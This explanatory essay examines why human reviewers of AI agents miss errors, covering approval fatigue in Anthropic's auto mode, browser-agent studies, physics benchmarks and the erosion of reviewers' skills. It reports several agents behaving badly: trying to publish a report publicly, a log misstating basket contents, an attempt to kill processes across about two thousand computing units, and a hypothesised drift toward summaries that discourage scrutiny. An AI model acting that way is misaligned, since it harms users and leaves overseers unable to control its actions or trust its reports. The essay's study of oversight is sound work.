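Anthropic was more cautious about replacing people in the earlier post. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Employees had refused to allow some of the 52, so attentive users do stop some dangerous actions. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in the August post it still recommends that users review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

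Fear of blame probably doesn't explain the testers' poor results, because nobody had threatened to penalise them for blocking a command. In ordinary work, too, a developer would be blamed more for approving a command that deletes a database than for refusing it. The decline over a session looks more like habituation, the tendency to respond less to something that keeps recurring. Blocking a command may also delay the work, which is a small deterrent to overriding, but this doesn't easily explain why the testers did so much worse after 50 requests.

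Users reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole task, but only 3% of its individual actions. Plans come up less often than permission requests and are easier to compare with what the user wants. The 39% rate shows that users aren't generally reluctant to overrule the agent, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch, because rejecting a plan may just be a way to ask for changes.

Reviewing the plan can't fully replace reviewing the actions, because an agent may do something the plan didn't mention. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. If users think they checked the work by approving the plan, they have less reason to read the requests that follow. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public website. A user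 who had approved a plan to upload the report would not have seen the publishing step in it.

### Errors that look reasonable

Reviewers may miss an agent's errors even when they look for them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to complete tasks with a web-browsing agent. The participants could edit its plan, watch it work and take over at any time.

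One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The person and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. Another task was to save a list of all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and 5 of 10 attempts failed. Adding a pizza to an online basket failed in only 1 of 9 attempts. In that attempt, the agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

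Finding these errors didn't require rare expertise, but the agent's record of its work was long and repetitive, and participants were running several tasks at once. In a later study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A summary of that process could make the error harder to catch, because it left out the step where the error occurred.

The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people who used the old interface were. With so few participants, the size of these effects is uncertain, but they suggest that an interface shouldn't be judged by how confident its users feel.

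This research shows that people miss agents' errors, but it doesn't show that more capable agents make errors that are harder to notice. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on that question. It tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each with a definite answer. With web search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The other three solved between 21 and 34.

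Some of the weaker agents' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. On one problem, two of them used five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. Opus made fewer and subtler mistakes. For example, it took the starting values for one calculation from a relevant research paper, although the question specified different ones. A reviewer who knew the paper might have found those values reassuring.

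This comparison covers few errors from the strongest agents and didn't test whether reviewers could find them. It is still suggestive because there is reason to expect the pattern. Developers and users tend to notice and fix obvious mistakes first, so those that remain are more likely to be ones that people overlook.

### Work beyond the reviewer's competence

The physics problems also show that reviewers can reject correct answers when an AI is better at the task than they are. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When the experts who had supplied those problems rechecked them, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in every such case.

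If the experts had simply been given the power to override the AI, they would have replaced correct answers with incorrect ones. They avoided this by checking both answers whenever they disagreed with the AI. That works well in physics, where people can redo a calculation to settle the matter, but a judge who disagrees with an algorithm about a defendant has no similar way to check which of them is right.

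Rechecking disagreements would also miss any mistake that the expert and the AI shared, because their answers would match and nobody would have a reason to look again. Shared mistakes become more likely the more reviewers learn from AI or use it to prepare their own answers. Some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems.

An independent check can also cost far more than the original work. A typical problem in the collection would take a world expert up to about a day without AI, and a physicist from a neighbouring field considerably longer. Astra's average cost was under $3. An institution that had an expert redo every calculation would lose most of the benefit of using the AI.

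Reviewers can still check some things without redoing the work. Anyone who compared Opus's starting values with those in the question could have found the discrepancy, even if they couldn't do the calculation. Reviewers may also know what the answer is for. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, agents don't share physicists' sense of which problems are interesting and aren't good at switching to a more tractable problem when they get stuck. The researchers didn't measure this, but their impressions suggest that a person who can no longer check the calculation may still be able to judge whether it was the right one to do.

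Reviewers therefore don't lose their ability to check AI work all at once. The law students who reviewed an AI assistant's work, for example, could read the passages it cited. A more capable system could make review easier by producing work that is easier to check, but benchmarks that score only the final answer give developers little reason to aim for this.

### Why overrides become harder to defend

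A more accurate AI also makes overriding riskier for the reviewer's reputation. In the earlier bell-curve example, 21% of the unpenalised reviewer's overrides are wrong when the algorithm errs 25% of the time. That share rises to 26% when the algorithm errs 10% of the time, and to 33% when it errs 1% of the time.

The reviewer's evidence and judgment are equally good in each case, and only the algorithm has changed. A manager who looked only at the record would see someone who rarely overrode a nearly perfect system and was wrong in a third of those overrides. If the manager responded by penalising failed overrides, the reviewer would need even stronger evidence before overriding the system again.

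Other people's view of the AI could add to the pressure to defer to it. When mock jurors learned how often an AI was wrong when it reported no abnormality, they were less harsh on a radiologist who had missed the same abnormality as the AI. They might be harsher on a radiologist who had overruled an AI they knew was almost never wrong. That is a guess, and doctors might face less blame than expected if courts accepted that a justified override can turn out badly.

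Compliance bias plausibly grows stronger as AI becomes more capable, but no experiment described here has varied an AI's accuracy and measured how much more blame people get for overriding a more accurate one. In Anthropic's test and Dell'Acqua's experiment, lapses in attention alone could explain why reviewers failed to correct mistakes.

### Does reviewing AI erode the skill it requires?

People who stop doing a task may also become worse at judging it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator is supposed to take over in the rare, difficult cases the machine can't handle.

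Mitchell and colleagues bring together existing research on loss of skill, weaker vigilance and reduced critical thinking among people who use automation, but present no new experiment. One initial study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. In interviews and other accounts, developers describe feeling distant from code they have to review but didn't write. Beginners may be at particular risk because they might never acquire the skill that later review depends on.

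Much of this evidence comes from people using AI to do a task, and reviewing an AI's work could be different. A doctor still practises diagnosis when carefully checking an AI's diagnoses, but not when just clicking "accept". Brain connectivity during a writing task is also weak evidence of whether someone would later notice a mistake in an essay.

Lost skill is also different from fatigue. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer commands as a session went on, but they can't have forgotten within an hour or two what a dangerous command looks like. A rest might have restored their attention. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more of a chatbot's wrong answers when they received a bonus and immediate feedback, which suggests that some of their failures came from lack of effort. To show a loss of skill, researchers would need to test reviewers without AI before and after months of reviewing, and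 compare them with people who kept doing the work themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way, which is more mentally demanding. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Their argument is a good reason to expect reviewers to struggle, but it doesn't show that reviewers' skills decline.

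Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and records can help with this problem, but point out that people rarely examine every detail and may trust a wrong answer more because it comes with an explanation. The browser agent experiment supports their view, since the improved interface made people faster and more confident but not much more accurate.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage close reading. Users would then examine its work even less, and their approvals would become even less reliable as a measure of its quality. The researchers present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed it.

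Proposed remedies include regular work without AI to counter skill loss, enforced breaks to reduce fatigue, rotation between tasks, and planted errors, with retraining for reviewers who miss them. Under the same proposals, employers would also remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and would not let people give approvals that benefit them.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers could track how quickly people approve actions and how often they disagree, but warn that this is a form of surveillance and that people may change their behavior to score well. For example, a reviewer who must disagree a certain number of times can do so by overriding correct actions.

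### When rare errors still justify review

The value of review depends on how much damage a failure would do, so review can be worthwhile even if an AI almost never fails. In one incident at Anthropic, auto mode blocked an agent's attempt to stop processes across about two thousand computing units, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of which would cause $10,000 of damage, and reviewing each action costs $1 in someone's time. If reviewers catch 17% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, review saves $1,700 on average and costs $1,000. If they catch 5%, as the testers did after 50 or more requests, it saves only $500 on average, less than it costs.

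Now suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 actions are hard to reverse, and that the dangerous one is always among them. Reviewing those 50 costs $50 and, at the 17% catch rate, still saves $1,700. Reviewers' attention is also less likely to fade. They may catch more than 17% of dangerous actions, because people are less likely to approve requests out of habit when the requests are rare.

Anthropic applies part of this logic in auto mode, which allows edits inside a user's project folder without a check because developers can undo them later. But it is hard to know in advance which actions are dangerous. If the damaging action looked like a routine edit, reviewers concentrating on the 50 would miss it, and the institution would need an automated check on the rest or a way to limit the damage.

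If wrongly blocking a command wastes a few minutes and wrongly approving one destroys a month of work, a developer should block even commands that are probably safe. Most of these blocks will be unnecessary, so this kind of review works only if nobody penalises the developer for false alarms.
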